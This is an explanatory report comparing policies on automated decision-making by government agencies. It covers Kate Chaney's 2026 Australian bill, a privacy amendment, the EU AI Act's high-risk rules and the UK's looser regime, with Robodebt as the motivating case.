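The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* promises a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, but gives no date or detail. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended such regulation in July 2023. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government also proposed an AI safety regulator after the Medicare breach.

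Kate Chaney's bill is much more specific. It would require agencies to assess risks before they automate a decision, and would generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgments, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit systems and oversee a public register of them. The register would address a lack of disclosure. Kate Chaney MP (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions and only four said so on their websites. Chaney also told Parliament that automation can free staff to concentrate on complex cases, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government has a majority in the lower house, so her bill cannot pass there without its support.

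Australia's December 2026 privacy amendment is narrower, since it only requires organisations to disclose that they use automation for certain decisions. These include decisions about eligibility for benefits, whether or not they favour the person, according to *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Public bodies will have to assess how it could affect people's rights before they use it. But the developer of a benefits system can generally certify its own compliance without independent approval. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover systems like Robodebt or BOSCO. Chaney's bill, by contrast, is aimed at automated decisions of any kind.

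The British Act loosens restrictions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health records. In return, people must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These protections all depend on the affected person acting after the decision, which few people did in the cases where software went wrong.
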